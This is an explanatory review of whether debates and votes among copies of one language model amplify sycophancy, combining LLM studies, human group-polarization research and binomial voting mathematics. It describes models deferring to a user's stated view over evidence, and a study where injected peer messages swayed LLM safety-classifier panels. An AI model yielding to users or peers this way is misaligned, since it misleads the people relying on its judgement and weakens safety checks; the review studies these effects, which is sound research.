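# Do multi-agent debates among copies of one model amplify agreement with the human?

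## What is being asked and how it could be measured

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own before one answer goes back to the person who asked. Suppose a woman asks whether to repair or replace a faulty ten-year-old boiler and mentions that she leans towards replacing it. Five copies of one model each write a recommendation, read the other four and write again. The program then sends her the recommendation that most of the copies ended on, which is to replace the boiler. All five copies read her remark before writing anything and then read one another's recommendations, so their opinions were not independent, though she might take the result as five opinions in her favour.

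Language models tend to move towards an answer once a user favours it, and discussion among copies could weaken or strengthen that tendency. Five copies might catch a weak argument that one copy lets through. They might also push each other further towards the user's answer, as people do in group polarization, where discussion moves a group's average further in the direction it already leaned. Finding out which happens requires comparing how often the group and a single copy agree with the user, and that comparison is easy to get wrong.

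### Copies, and three ways to combine them

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they have the same knowledge and habits from training. Their answers can still differ because a language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so two copies can respond differently to the same prompt. The operator can also give each copy a different prompt or role. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) told their copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and the group's score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They used only 100 questions, so the gain is well within the margin of error. Once a discussion begins, each copy also has its own conversation history.

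Copies of one model can give different answers even when random sampling is turned off. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the likeliest word. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 multiple-choice questions.

The usual debate procedure comes from Du and colleagues. Each agent (a model instance taking part in a group procedure) first answers the question alone. The program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's context, with an instruction to update its response, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds. When the instruction offered the others' opinions merely "as additional advice", the copies took longer to converge and ended on better answers. The researchers still found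 the agents "agreeable", and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Debates usually end in one shared answer, but this isn't guaranteed, so Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, take the most frequent of the agents' last answers.

In critique, one agent writes a draft, another comments on it, and the writer revises. A single copy of the model can do both jobs. Du and colleagues called this single-copy version "reflection" and used it as one of the baselines they compared with debate.

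In a majority vote, each copy answers once without seeing the others, and a program returns the most common answer. The vote is a useful comparison for debate because it shows the effect of counting alone. Wynn and colleagues counted the same agents' answers before and after they talked, so any difference between the two counts came from the talking.

### Where the human's view comes in

In the boiler example, every copy reads the user's remark in its prompt. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup. Each agent reads the user's claim before its first answer, and the program repeats the claim in every later round alongside the other agents' latest replies.

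The view can also arrive as a message from a participant. A person might join the discussion halfway through, or only one of the five copies might talk to the user and pass her preference on. The other four would then read it as that copy's opinion and might never learn whose it was. Who the view is attributed to probably makes some difference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when the prompt attributed it to the user than to a neutral third party.

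The human may instead be the judge, which is the older sense of "debate" in AI safety. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems argue in front of a person who could not check the answer unaided. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this kind of debate from debate meant to produce an answer. If the debaters know what the judge already thinks, they can tailor their arguments to it. A study should then measure the judge's verdict, or the arguments the judge heard, more than the debaters' own positions.

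### Yielding to the user and yielding to the others

A single transcript can contain both sycophancy and peer conformity. Sycophancy means moving towards the user's stated view because the user holds it, rather than because of evidence. Peer conformity means moving towards other agents' answer because they hold it.

Suppose that all five copies would have recommended repair if the woman hadn't mentioned her preference. She does mention it, and three of them start by recommending "replace". No copy has read another's answer yet, so the change can only come from her remark. In the next round, the other two read those three recommendations and switch. They may be conforming to their peers, or they may be yielding to the user on a second reading, since her remark is still in the prompt. To tell which, an experimenter would have to show them the same three recommendations with her remark deleted.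 The distinction hardly matters to the woman, who gets five recommendations to replace that all result from her own remark, three directly and two perhaps through the other copies.

Researchers do not use "sycophancy" and "conformity" consistently. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) applies "sycophancy" to agents that give in to each other. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Chen (2026) use "sycophancy" for yielding to a single authoritative user and "conformity" for yielding to a consensus of three agents, but they argue that both have the same mechanism and call conformity "scaled sycophancy". They may be right, but the terms need to stay separate here because the question is whether yielding to peers amplifies yielding to the user.

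These definitions depend on why a model agrees, which is hard to observe. A user who leans towards a new boiler may know things about the old one that she left out, so her preference is weak evidence for replacing it. *BASIL* (2025) therefore objects to measuring sycophancy by counting switched answers, since some switches may be rational. Shapira and colleagues go further and treat the user's claim as one more piece of information, to which models give too much weight. In their tests, the user's wrong answer swayed models about as much when the prompt said that only an independent grader would see the reply, which is some evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) reserves the word "sycophancy" for shifts in which the model loses some independent judgement, so genuine agreement does not count.

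Agreeing with the user is not always an error. Whether to repair or replace may depend on how much the owner minds cold mornings, and then an adviser who sides with her has made no mistake. Kasprova and colleagues always have the user endorse a wrong answer, which makes scoring simple but doesn't show how the same group would treat a user who was right or who asked a question of taste. Qian avoids this problem by using survey questions on political and social issues, which have no correct answers, so a change of position is neither an error nor a correction. Yielding to peers can also improve or reduce accuracy. Hao and colleagues counted 960 cases in which a copy that had held firm on its own adopted a peer's answer. Of these, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 swapped one wrong answer for another.

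### The four-cell comparison

An experimenter can observe how often the answer matches the user's view when she states it and when she does not. The user effect is the difference between these two rates. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy in nearly the same way, as a change in the answer caused by the user's statement, and excludes agreement that would have occurred anyway. Measuring the user effect for both a single copy and the group gives four cells. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of runs that end in "replace".

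| | User silent | User favours "replace" | User effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Group of five | 25% | 60% | 35 points |

Amplification is the group's user effect minus the single copy's:

(60 − 25) − (50 − 30) = 15 points.

The 10-point difference in the column where the user speaks (60% against 50%) understates the effect, because the group was less inclined to recommend replacement to begin with.

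Such percentages are fairly easy to get from models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model, unlike a human subject, can answer the same question many times under identical conditions. But the measure takes many runs because it is a difference between two differences and includes the noise from all four cells. With 100 independent runs per cell, the margin of error on those 15 points would be about 18 points either way, so the result could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs per cell, the margin would be about 6 points.

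Also, if a single copy already sides with the user 95% of the time, the group can add at most five percentage points, however strongly its members influence each other. Comparing odds instead of percentage points helps with this problem. In the example, her remark multiplies a single copy's odds of saying "replace" by 2.3 and the group's by 4.5, so the effect is larger for the group on either scale.

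The column where the user is silent helps separate the user's influence from the model's own preference. Suppose a model recommends replacing old boilers 70% of the time regardless of what the user says, and debate among five copies raises that to 90%, again regardless of what she says. A user who wants a new boiler will get agreement more often from the group than from a single copy, and a user who would rather repair will get it less often, 10% of the time instead of 30%. The user's effect is zero for both the single copy and the group, so amplification is also zero.

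Groups of agents seem to drift like this towards the answer their model already favours. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares the majority view after discussion with the answer the underlying model gives when asked directly. The two generally matched in 65 to 76% of cases, although the agents had started from different evidence and different stances. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models revise an estimate after reading a peer's, then used those measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. A population's final estimate depended mainly on the model's own bias and on how the messages were worded. An experimenter can distinguish this drift from deference to the user by having the user favour each answer in turn.

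Published experiments tend to cover only some of the cells. Hao and colleagues tested single copies, votes and debates, all without a user's opinion, so they filled only the left-hand column. Kasprova and colleagues filled three cells: single models on a neutral question, single models facing the user's claim, and the group after it has discussed that claim. They did not test discussion without a user's opinion, and their six agents are six different models. Their neutral question asks the model to pick one of four options, while the version with the user asks whether her answer is correct, so some of the shift between them could come from the change of format.

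### The re-asking control

A model asked the same question twice will sometimes change its answer even with no new information. A debate asks every agent the question again in each round, so some answers would change even if the agents never saw each other's answers. The re-asking control measures how often this happens by asking a single agent the question again without showing it any other agent's answer.

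Hao and colleagues did this with their GPT-4o copies, on the questions where the five had disagreed. Each copy answered again under three conditions. It changed its answer 37% of the time when re-asked alone, 47% after seeing the others' answers, and 51% after seeing their reasoning as well. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of that 51% to the peers, although more than a third of the answers change without them. Of the answers that stayed the same when the copy was re-asked alone, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the copy could see one. This figure may be slightly high, since a copy that kept its answer in one re-ask might have changed it in another. These were also the questions on which GPT-4o's answers were least stable.

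The rate at which a model changes its answers when re-asked alone varies too much between models to be taken from another study. On the same test, Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider.

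Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, found something similar in six small open models. The models lost 10.3% of their correct answers when simply asked to double-check, 19.7% when given six lines of neutral reminders that suggested no answer, and 66.5% when the inserted lines asserted a wrong answer without naming a speaker. Much of what looks like deference to peers may therefore be a response to seeing an answer in the prompt. The same may be true of agreement with the user, because a user who states her view also puts her answer in the prompt.

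The cleanest control is the same debate with the other agents' responses removed. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) uses this control, keeping the message to each agent and the number of rounds the same, and reports every effect of debate as a difference from it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly compares debate among copies of one model with copies that correct themselves in isolation.

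For the four-cell comparison, this means giving the single copy as many turns as each member of the group gets, both with the user silent and with her view in the prompt. Suppose that in the boiler example, a single copy re-asked for the same number of rounds went from 28% with the user silent to 58% with her view in the prompt. Its user effect would be 30 points instead of 20, so 10 of the 15 points of amplification would come from asking repeatedly with her remark in view, and the other five would come from the other copies.

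## Group polarization in human groups and its two main explanations

In hundreds of experiments since 1961, people who leaned the same way on an issue leaned further that way after discussing it. Copies of one model differ from these groups because they share everything they learned in training and have no standing among friends to protect. The explanations of the human result are more useful here than the result itself, because they lead to different predictions about how five copies would influence one another.

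### From the risky shift to group polarization

James Stoner found the effect in 1961, in a master's thesis at MIT. He used choice dilemmas, short stories in which someone must choose between a safe option and a riskier, more rewarding one. In a well-known example, an electrical engineer with a secure job gets an offer from a new company that may fail. Each participant names the lowest chance of the company surviving that would justify the move, so "1 in 10" is a riskier answer than "9 in 10". After answering alone, the members of a group discuss the story and agree on a single answer. Stoner's groups agreed on riskier answers than their members had given on average. *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) recounts that this surprised psychologists, because research on conformity had led them to expect groups to settle near the middle. In a later experiment, the members'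 own answers were still riskier up to six weeks after the discussion.

People called this the "risky shift" until other researchers found dilemmas on which groups became more cautious. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) then showed that the shift didn't depend on risk. They had French secondary-school students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom the students rather liked, and Americans, whom they rather disliked. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average attitude to de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and the average attitude to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The figures come from a review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, *Group-Induced Extremization*. Both changes were modest, about a quarter to half a point, but each went in the direction the students already leaned. The students still held their new attitudes when asked individually afterwards.

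David Myers and George Bishop (1970) grouped people by racial prejudice before letting them talk. After the discussion, the gap between the prejudiced and unprejudiced groups had grown from about four points to more than six on a 19-point scale. In a mock trial, Myers and Martin Kaplan varied the evidence to make the defendant look either guilty or innocent. Discussion pushed the jurors' judgments further in the direction the evidence had already moved them. As in the boiler case, the group's initial lean came from something outside the group.

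Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested group polarization in a setting closer to ordinary politics. They brought together 63 citizens of Colorado, in separate groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The sample was small and came from only two cities, but the result matches the laboratory work.

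Several early experiments also included a version of the re-asking control, in which people answered the same questions twice with no discussion in between. According to Lamm and colleagues, these people did not become more extreme. Language models answer repeated questions less consistently than the students did, so the control is more important in experiments with copies of a model.

### A shift of the average and convergence on it

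During a discussion, opinions can move closer together, and their average can also move. A single number can easily hide which of these happened. *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (Friedkin, 1999) uses "choice shift" for any difference between a group's average opinion before and after discussion. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) defines group polarization more narrowly, as a shift in which all members start on the same side of the neutral point and their average then moves further away from it.

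Suppose that four people rate a proposal from −5 to +5 and start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of +1.5. If they all settle on +1.5, they have converged but the average has not moved. In an example from Lamm and colleagues, the same four people start at these ratings, but the lone opponent moves from −2 to 0 and nobody else moves. The average rises to +2.0, so the group looks more extreme, although no member's view has become more extreme and one has become milder. Lamm and colleagues argue that much of the published effect consists of minorities giving way like this, but not all of it, because groups whose members all start on one side also shift.

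Most tests of language models use a fixed list of answers, so a copy that already recommends replacing the boiler cannot recommend it more strongly. If three of five copies start with "replace" and the other two join them, the group's share of "replace" rises from 60% to 100% only because a minority gave in. To see polarization in the narrower sense, an experimenter would need copies that all lean the same way at the start and a graded answer, such as a rating from 0 to 100 of how strongly each copy recommends replacement.

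### New arguments as the cause

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur proposed that discussion shifts opinions because people hear arguments they hadn't thought of. In their persuasive-arguments theory, every issue has a pool of possible arguments, and each person knows only some of them. A person's opinion reflects the balance of the arguments they know. People mostly voice arguments for the side they favour, so when a whole group leans one way, each member hears new reasons to lean further.

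Take three neighbours who discuss the broken boiler, and count each argument as one point for or against replacing it.

- Ana knows that a new boiler would cut the gas bill and come with a warranty, and that it costs a lot. She stands at +1.
- Ben knows that spare parts are getting scarce, that the old boiler might fail in January, and that a new one costs a lot. He also stands at +1.
- Cleo knows that a new boiler would cut the gas bill and run more quietly, and that it costs a lot. She stands at +1 too.

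After talking, all three know five arguments for replacement and one against, so all three are at +4. They had all counted the one objection already, so hearing it again changed nothing. If all three had started with Ana's list, they would have stayed at +1 however long they talked. The strength of an argument also matters. If a fourth neighbour had known that the fault was a cheap valve, and that argument was worth four points, it could have brought everyone to zero.

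Ebbe Ebbesen and Richard Bowers (1974) counted the arguments in discussions of twelve choice dilemmas and found that the proportion favouring risk correlated at 0.83 with the group's shift. To test whether the arguments caused the shift, they also played people recorded discussions in which they had set the proportion of risky arguments at levels between 10% and 90%. The size and direction of the shift followed the proportion. Colin Silverthorne (1971) made people more cautious on dilemmas that normally produce a shift towards risk by having them produce arguments for caution. The finding most relevant to copies of one model comes from Vinokur and Burnstein (1974), who found, according to Hale's review, that arguments every member of a group already knew did not persuade anyone.

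The theory also makes a prediction about evenly split groups. If arguments cause the shift, each half hears reasons it lacked, and the two halves should move closer together. If each half instead tries to live up to its own side's values, they should move apart. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The halves moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The halves closed less of the gap on widely discussed topics, which fits the theory if people already know most of the arguments on them.

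### Other people's positions as the cause

Social-comparison theory can explain polarization even when group members hear no new arguments. It assumes that people want to be at least as good as those around them on whatever the group values, such as boldness, prudence or loyalty to a cause. Most also assume that they already are. When the others reveal their positions, some members discover that they are only average and move further in the valued direction. Roger Brown, quoted in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995), described virtue as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". If every member tries to differ from the mean in this way, the group's average shifts in the valued direction.

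Part of this is well supported. In many studies, people's own answers fell between the one they expected from the average person and the one they admired most. But this pattern appeared only when researchers asked for the person's own answer first, and it is unclear whether people make such comparisons unprompted.

A more direct test is to show people only the others' positions. Researchers have asked people for an answer, shown them the rest of the group's answers, and asked again. Some found no reliable shift, and the others found a shift about half as large as discussion produces. Helmut Lamm and Myers suspected that people treated their first answer as a public commitment and were reluctant to abandon it without a reason. Myers, Bach and Schreiber (1974) avoided this by showing one set of people's answers to a second set who had not yet answered. The second set gave more extreme answers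 than the first, by about as much as after a discussion. Myers (1977) then showed the second set's answers to a third set, who were more extreme than the first but no more extreme than the second, so the effect did not keep growing.

Hearing others' positions can also move people through conformity, even if they aren't trying to outdo the average. Levitan and Verhulst (2015) asked people for their attitudes in private, then in a group of trained confederates who stated different views, then in private again. The participants moved towards the confederates without hearing any arguments, and some of the change lasted. This conformity pulls people towards the others' position, whereas social comparison should take them past it.

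### Attempts to separate the two explanations

Burnstein, Vinokur and Yaacov Trope (1973) gave people five or twenty-five arguments and showed them the positions of one or five others. More arguments produced larger shifts, but more positions made no reliable difference overall. Hale points out, however, that people who saw few arguments but five positions still shifted reliably on the risky dilemmas.

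In another experiment, Burnstein and Vinokur tried to stop people from working out where the others stood. They told each group that some members would have to argue for positions they didn't hold, and then let everyone argue for what they really thought. Opinions still shifted on all but one of the dilemmas. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron (1977) objected that the deception had been too weak. Only 14% of the participants had no idea what position the others were arguing for, and 23% guessed correctly that everyone was being sincere. When Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment, they found a shift on only one of five dilemmas.

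Burnstein and Vinokur (1975) also showed participants other members' choices, then gave some participants time to think of arguments about the dilemma and kept the rest busy with an unrelated task. Only those who had time to think shifted. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that seeing a surprising position matters because it makes a person think of reasons someone might hold it. Sanders and Baron replied that the unrelated task could equally have stopped people from thinking about how they compared with the others. In their view, people shift because of the comparison, and arguments make the shift easier to justify. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, written in reply to Sanders and Baron, defends the position that arguments are enough to cause the shift.

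Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis mostly ended the dispute. Isenberg concluded that both processes are real and usually occur together. The average correlation with shifts in opinion was about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments and about 0.44 in tests of social comparison. Squaring these suggests that persuasive arguments accounted for roughly 56% of the variation in shifts and social comparison for roughly 19%. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the two sets of experiments varied what they were testing to different degrees, and an experimenter can vary arguments much more sharply than a person's wish to look good.

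### Repetition and unequal influence

Neither theory pays much attention to how speaking in a discussion affects the speaker. To separate this effect from that of listening, Brauer and colleagues formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, and had them meet in pairs for 15 one-minute discussions. They independently varied how often each student spoke and heard about each issue, so a student might state a view on one issue six times and never mention another. Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. In a second experiment, they told some groups to reuse arguments and others to avoid it, and the effect was again stronger in the groups that reused them.

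That fits poorly with the idea that only new arguments count, because people who repeat one another's arguments add little that is new. It also resembles a multi-agent debate more closely than Burnstein and Vinokur's experiments do, because a debating copy restates its answer in every round, usually after reading several versions of the same argument.

Friedkin's criticism goes further than this, since both theories explain the shift by something about the group as a whole, such as its pool of arguments or its shared values. Friedkin argues that choice shifts arise everywhere from inequalities in how much members influence one another. Suppose three people start at 1, 2 and 6, an average of 3. If they weigh each other equally, they end at 3. If each gives 60% of the weight to the person at 6 and 20% to each of the others, they end at 4.2, although nobody heard a new argument or tried to outdo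 anyone. If the person at 1 gets the 60% instead, they end at 2.2. On this account, the outcome depends on whom people listen to, and groups need not become more extreme.

Gabbay and colleagues raise a related complaint, that neither theory can predict what a given group will do once its members also feel pressure to agree. They had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on American football games, where a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than a set margin. All three members of a group preferred the same side of the bet, so under both theories, bets should have risen whichever side it was. They rose significantly only in groups that preferred the favourite. In their account, groups talked about who would win because football fans find that easier to discuss than whether a team will beat the margin. Confident backers of the favourite sound much alike on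 that question even when their bets differ, so they easily form a majority and pull the group towards the larger bet.

Some real discussions don't polarize people. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied a 2010 event at which nearly 3,000 Americans in 19 cities spent a day discussing the federal budget. The organisers seated them at random, typically ten to a table, and gave them balanced background material. Opinions did not change in the usual pattern of polarization, and people who found their table's discussion well informed were the most likely to accept policies they had been inclined to reject. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that at another deliberation, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% after discussions based on evidence about taxes and crime. Persuasive-arguments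 theory can easily account for both cases, because people at a mixed table with a good briefing hear new arguments against their own side, which the citizens of Boulder mostly did not hear when they talked to one another.

### Answering to someone whose views are known

Unlike a group of copies, these human groups didn't report to a person whose opinion they knew beforehand. The closest human research is on accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify one's views to somebody. In an experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983, people wrote down their thoughts on affirmative action, capital punishment and defence spending. Some expected to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative, or a person whose politics they didn't know. Those who knew the other person's politics shifted their stated views towards that person's. Those who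 didn't know wrote more complex accounts that paid more attention to both sides, apparently because they had to be ready for any objection.

Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) found that people's response to an audience depends on whether they have already committed themselves to a position. Those who had not yet done so again shifted towards the audience's known views, which Tetlock and colleagues describe as an easy way to save mental effort. Those who had already stated a position put most of their effort into defending it.

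In these experiments, individuals rather than groups faced the audience, so the results correspond to the "single copy" row of the four-cell comparison. They show a user effect in people, but not whether discussion would have enlarged it. That prediction has to come from the theories of polarization.

### What each theory predicts for copies

Persuasive-arguments theory implies that copies of one model should shift each other's views little, because they share weights and each can in principle produce any argument the others can. But each answer includes only some of those arguments, so a copy may still read arguments that it left out of its own answer. The shift should therefore be largest when first answers are short, and smaller when each copy lists all the considerations it can find before reading the others' answers.

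The user's remark can affect which arguments the copies voice. If the user is silent, each copy might write two arguments for replacing the boiler and two against, which scores zero under the same point count as before. If the copies read that she leans towards replacement, each might write three for and one against, which scores +2. The effect of the debate then depends on how the copies' lists differ.

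| Arguments the five copies write after her remark | Different arguments in the whole group | Score after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All write the same list | 3 for, 1 against | +2 |
| They vary mostly in the arguments for replacing | 5 for, 1 against | +4 |
| They vary mostly in the objection they mention | 3 for, 4 against | −1 |

If the group would have stayed at zero with the user silent, its user effect is 2, 4 or −1 points, compared with 2 for a single copy. So under the same theory, debate could leave sycophancy unchanged, double it, or turn it into a shift away from the user's view. Debate amplifies sycophancy only if the arguments on the user's side, rather than the objections, vary from copy to copy. The objections are probably more often the ones that vary when the user favours a weak option with one obvious attraction and many drawbacks. An experimenter could check which side's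 arguments vary more by counting the distinct arguments on each side in the first answers, before any copy has read another's.

On this account, exchanging bare positions should have almost no effect, unless a copy that sees "replace" four times thinks up reasons for it, as Burnstein and Vinokur supposed people do. The results of Hao and colleagues are some evidence against applying the theory to copies, since the others' bare answers affected their copies more than the added reasoning did. But that experiment had no user, and a changed answer is not necessarily a more extreme one.

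Social-comparison theory predicts that copies will shift after seeing only each other's positions, in whatever direction they treat as desirable. If training has made agreement with the user desirable, a copy that rates replacement at 70 out of 100 and sees four others at 70 should move above 70, because it has learned that it is no more agreeable than the rest. If the user expresses no view, the same exchange should produce a smaller shift or a shift towards something else, such as caution. The difference between these two results would be amplification. Myers's experiment with three sets of people suggests that most of the movement should come in the first exchange.

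The two theories' predictions differ most for copies that begin with the same rating and the same arguments. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts no change because the copies have nothing new to learn from each other, while social comparison still predicts a rise. Conformity also predicts no change, since the copies already agree. To support social comparison, a rise would have to exceed that of a single copy restating its own view for as many rounds, because Brauer and colleagues' results suggest that restating a view could be enough to strengthen it.

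Friedkin's account implies that the user could pull the group towards her own view. Copies that weigh one another equally should settle on their average, but her remark may carry more weight than any of their answers. If each copy gives it some weight again in every round, the group will gradually move towards her view even if the copies contribute nothing new. The accountability experiments suggest that it also matters when, or whether, the copies learn her opinion. Copies that read it first should defer to it in their first answers and then defend those answers in the debate. Copies that answer before they learn it should resist it better, and copies that never learn it should examine both sides more thoroughly.

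Both explanations rest on assumptions that are true of people but may not be true of models. Persuasive-arguments theory assumes that hearing an argument a second time adds little. A model that reads the same point in five answers may treat it as five points, so copies could persuade each other without any new arguments. Social-comparison theory assumes that group members want to look good and have beliefs about where the others stand. Training on human approval might make a model act as if it wanted to look good, but nothing guarantees that it has those beliefs, and a copy may not treat the pasted answers as coming from anyone whose opinion of it matters. Hu and Qu's results suggest that much of the pull may not be social.

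The parallel with accountability has a similar weakness. Tetlock's participants expected to face the person they were writing for, but the independent-grader test by Shapira and colleagues suggests that models may not be trying to please a reader. A model can still flatter without that motive. Attempts to reproduce group polarization with language models can therefore show that the pattern occurs without showing that it has the same causes as in humans.

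## What mathematics predicts for votes and debates among copies

Theories of group polarization predict which way copies should shift, but not by how much. Simple probability models estimate the size of the shift, and they separate the effect of counting the copies' answers from that of letting the copies talk. Researchers built most of these models to calculate the chance of a correct answer, but the same algebra works for any answer, including the one the user favours.

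### Votes without discussion

Suppose that five copies have read the user's remark about the boiler, and each recommends "replace" with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes to "replace" if at least three copies choose it. A particular set of three copies says "replace" while the other two say "repair" with probability p³(1 − p)², and there are ten such sets. Adding the cases of four and five copies gives the probability that the majority sides with the user:

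M(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For any odd number n of copies, the formula adds up C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n.

If p is 0.6, the majority sides with the user with probability 0.683. If p is 0.4, that probability is 0.317. Voting amplifies whichever answer a single copy is more likely to give, and the effect grows with the number of copies. With 101 copies, 60% becomes about 98%. People usually cite this result, the Condorcet jury theorem, as a reason to trust majorities, but it doesn't justify trusting this one, because the copies may lean towards "replace" only because the user does.

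Voting can therefore amplify agreement with the user even when no copy has read another's answer. In the earlier boiler table, the user's remark raised a single copy's rate of "replace" from 30% to 50%. In a vote among five such copies, the rate of "replace" would rise from 16% to 50%, so the user effect grows from 20 points to 34. But if the remark raised a single copy's rate from 10% to 30%, the vote's rate would rise from 1% to 16%, and the effect would shrink from 20 points to 15. With five copies, a vote enlarges small shifts when a single copy's rate is between about 24% and 76% and shrinks them outside that range.

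Averages over many questions can hide this effect, so a study that reports a single average could find no amplification even if voting had changed the outcome on every question. Suppose a copy sides with the user 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Voting raises the 90% to 99.1% and lowers the 30% to 16.3%, so mean agreement falls from 60% to 57.7%. With very many copies it would fall to 50%, because the vote would always pick the copies' most frequent answer, which is the user's answer on only half the questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about accuracy, stating that a large vote is right on exactly the questions where the model's most frequent answer is right.

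Voting changes nothing among copies that always answer identically, since the majority answer is the one any of them would have given alone. Real copies fall between identical and independent. *Multi-agent Scaling* reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between answers sampled from one model. By a standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation, five such copies are worth between just over one and 1.6 independent votes. Mixing models does not remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine different models overlapped so much that the models were worth about two independent votes.

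The binomial formula can still hold for a single question despite these correlations. In the example with 90% and 30%, the copies answer each question independently, but their answers have a correlation of 0.375 across the whole set because they side with the user more on some questions than on others. An experimenter should therefore apply the formula to each question separately and then average the results.

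### How well the voting formula fits real models

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested the formula on six open models that classified content as safe or unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading one line from each of six simulated peers. The peers either all asserted the wrong label or all abstained. The panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six models did. The table gives the share of harmless items that the models flagged.

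| What the models had read | Average model | Panel, predicted | Panel, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstain | 56.5% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The vote corrected some of the models' mistakes when peers abstained, but it made the results worse when peers all gave the same wrong answer, as the formula predicts when most voters are more likely than not to be wrong. The prediction uses each model's own error rate. If all six models had flagged harmless items 87.5% of the time, the formula would predict that the vote flags 97% of them, but several models flagged almost everything, which was enough to decide every vote.

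The exact match at 100% is weak evidence for the formula, since almost any rule would predict nearly 100% when most of the voters always flag. The match at 43% is stronger evidence. The formula failed when the models judged alone, because they tended to make mistakes on the same items.

The results for harmful content fit the other half of the prediction. Wrong peer messages raised the average model's rate of missed harmful items from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. Misses stayed rare enough for the other voters to correct, so the same voting rule that enlarged the shift in false alarms nearly removed the shift in misses.

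These were six different models rather than copies of one, and the message came from simulated peers rather than a user. Another of Hu and Qu's conditions, in which a single "senior authority" told the models that harmful content was safe, suggests why the mix of models matters. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 99.4% of its correct judgments and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 75.8%, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B gave up none. A mixed panel averages over such differences. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B would nearly always abandon their correct judgments together, while five copies of Mistral-7B would keep theirs, so an average over mixed panels is a poor guide to how any particular same-model group would behave.

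Experiments on repeated sampling come closer to a vote among copies. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each answer 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times. Compared with a single answer, a vote among 64 lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions improved a lot. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly found that voting helped on easy questions and was useless or harmful on the hardest ones.

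When a model's most frequent answer is wrong, voting entrenches it. A user's remark could make a wrong answer the most frequent one. If the remark leads each copy to repeat her mistake 55% of the time, a majority vote among 65 copies will repeat it about 79% of the time.

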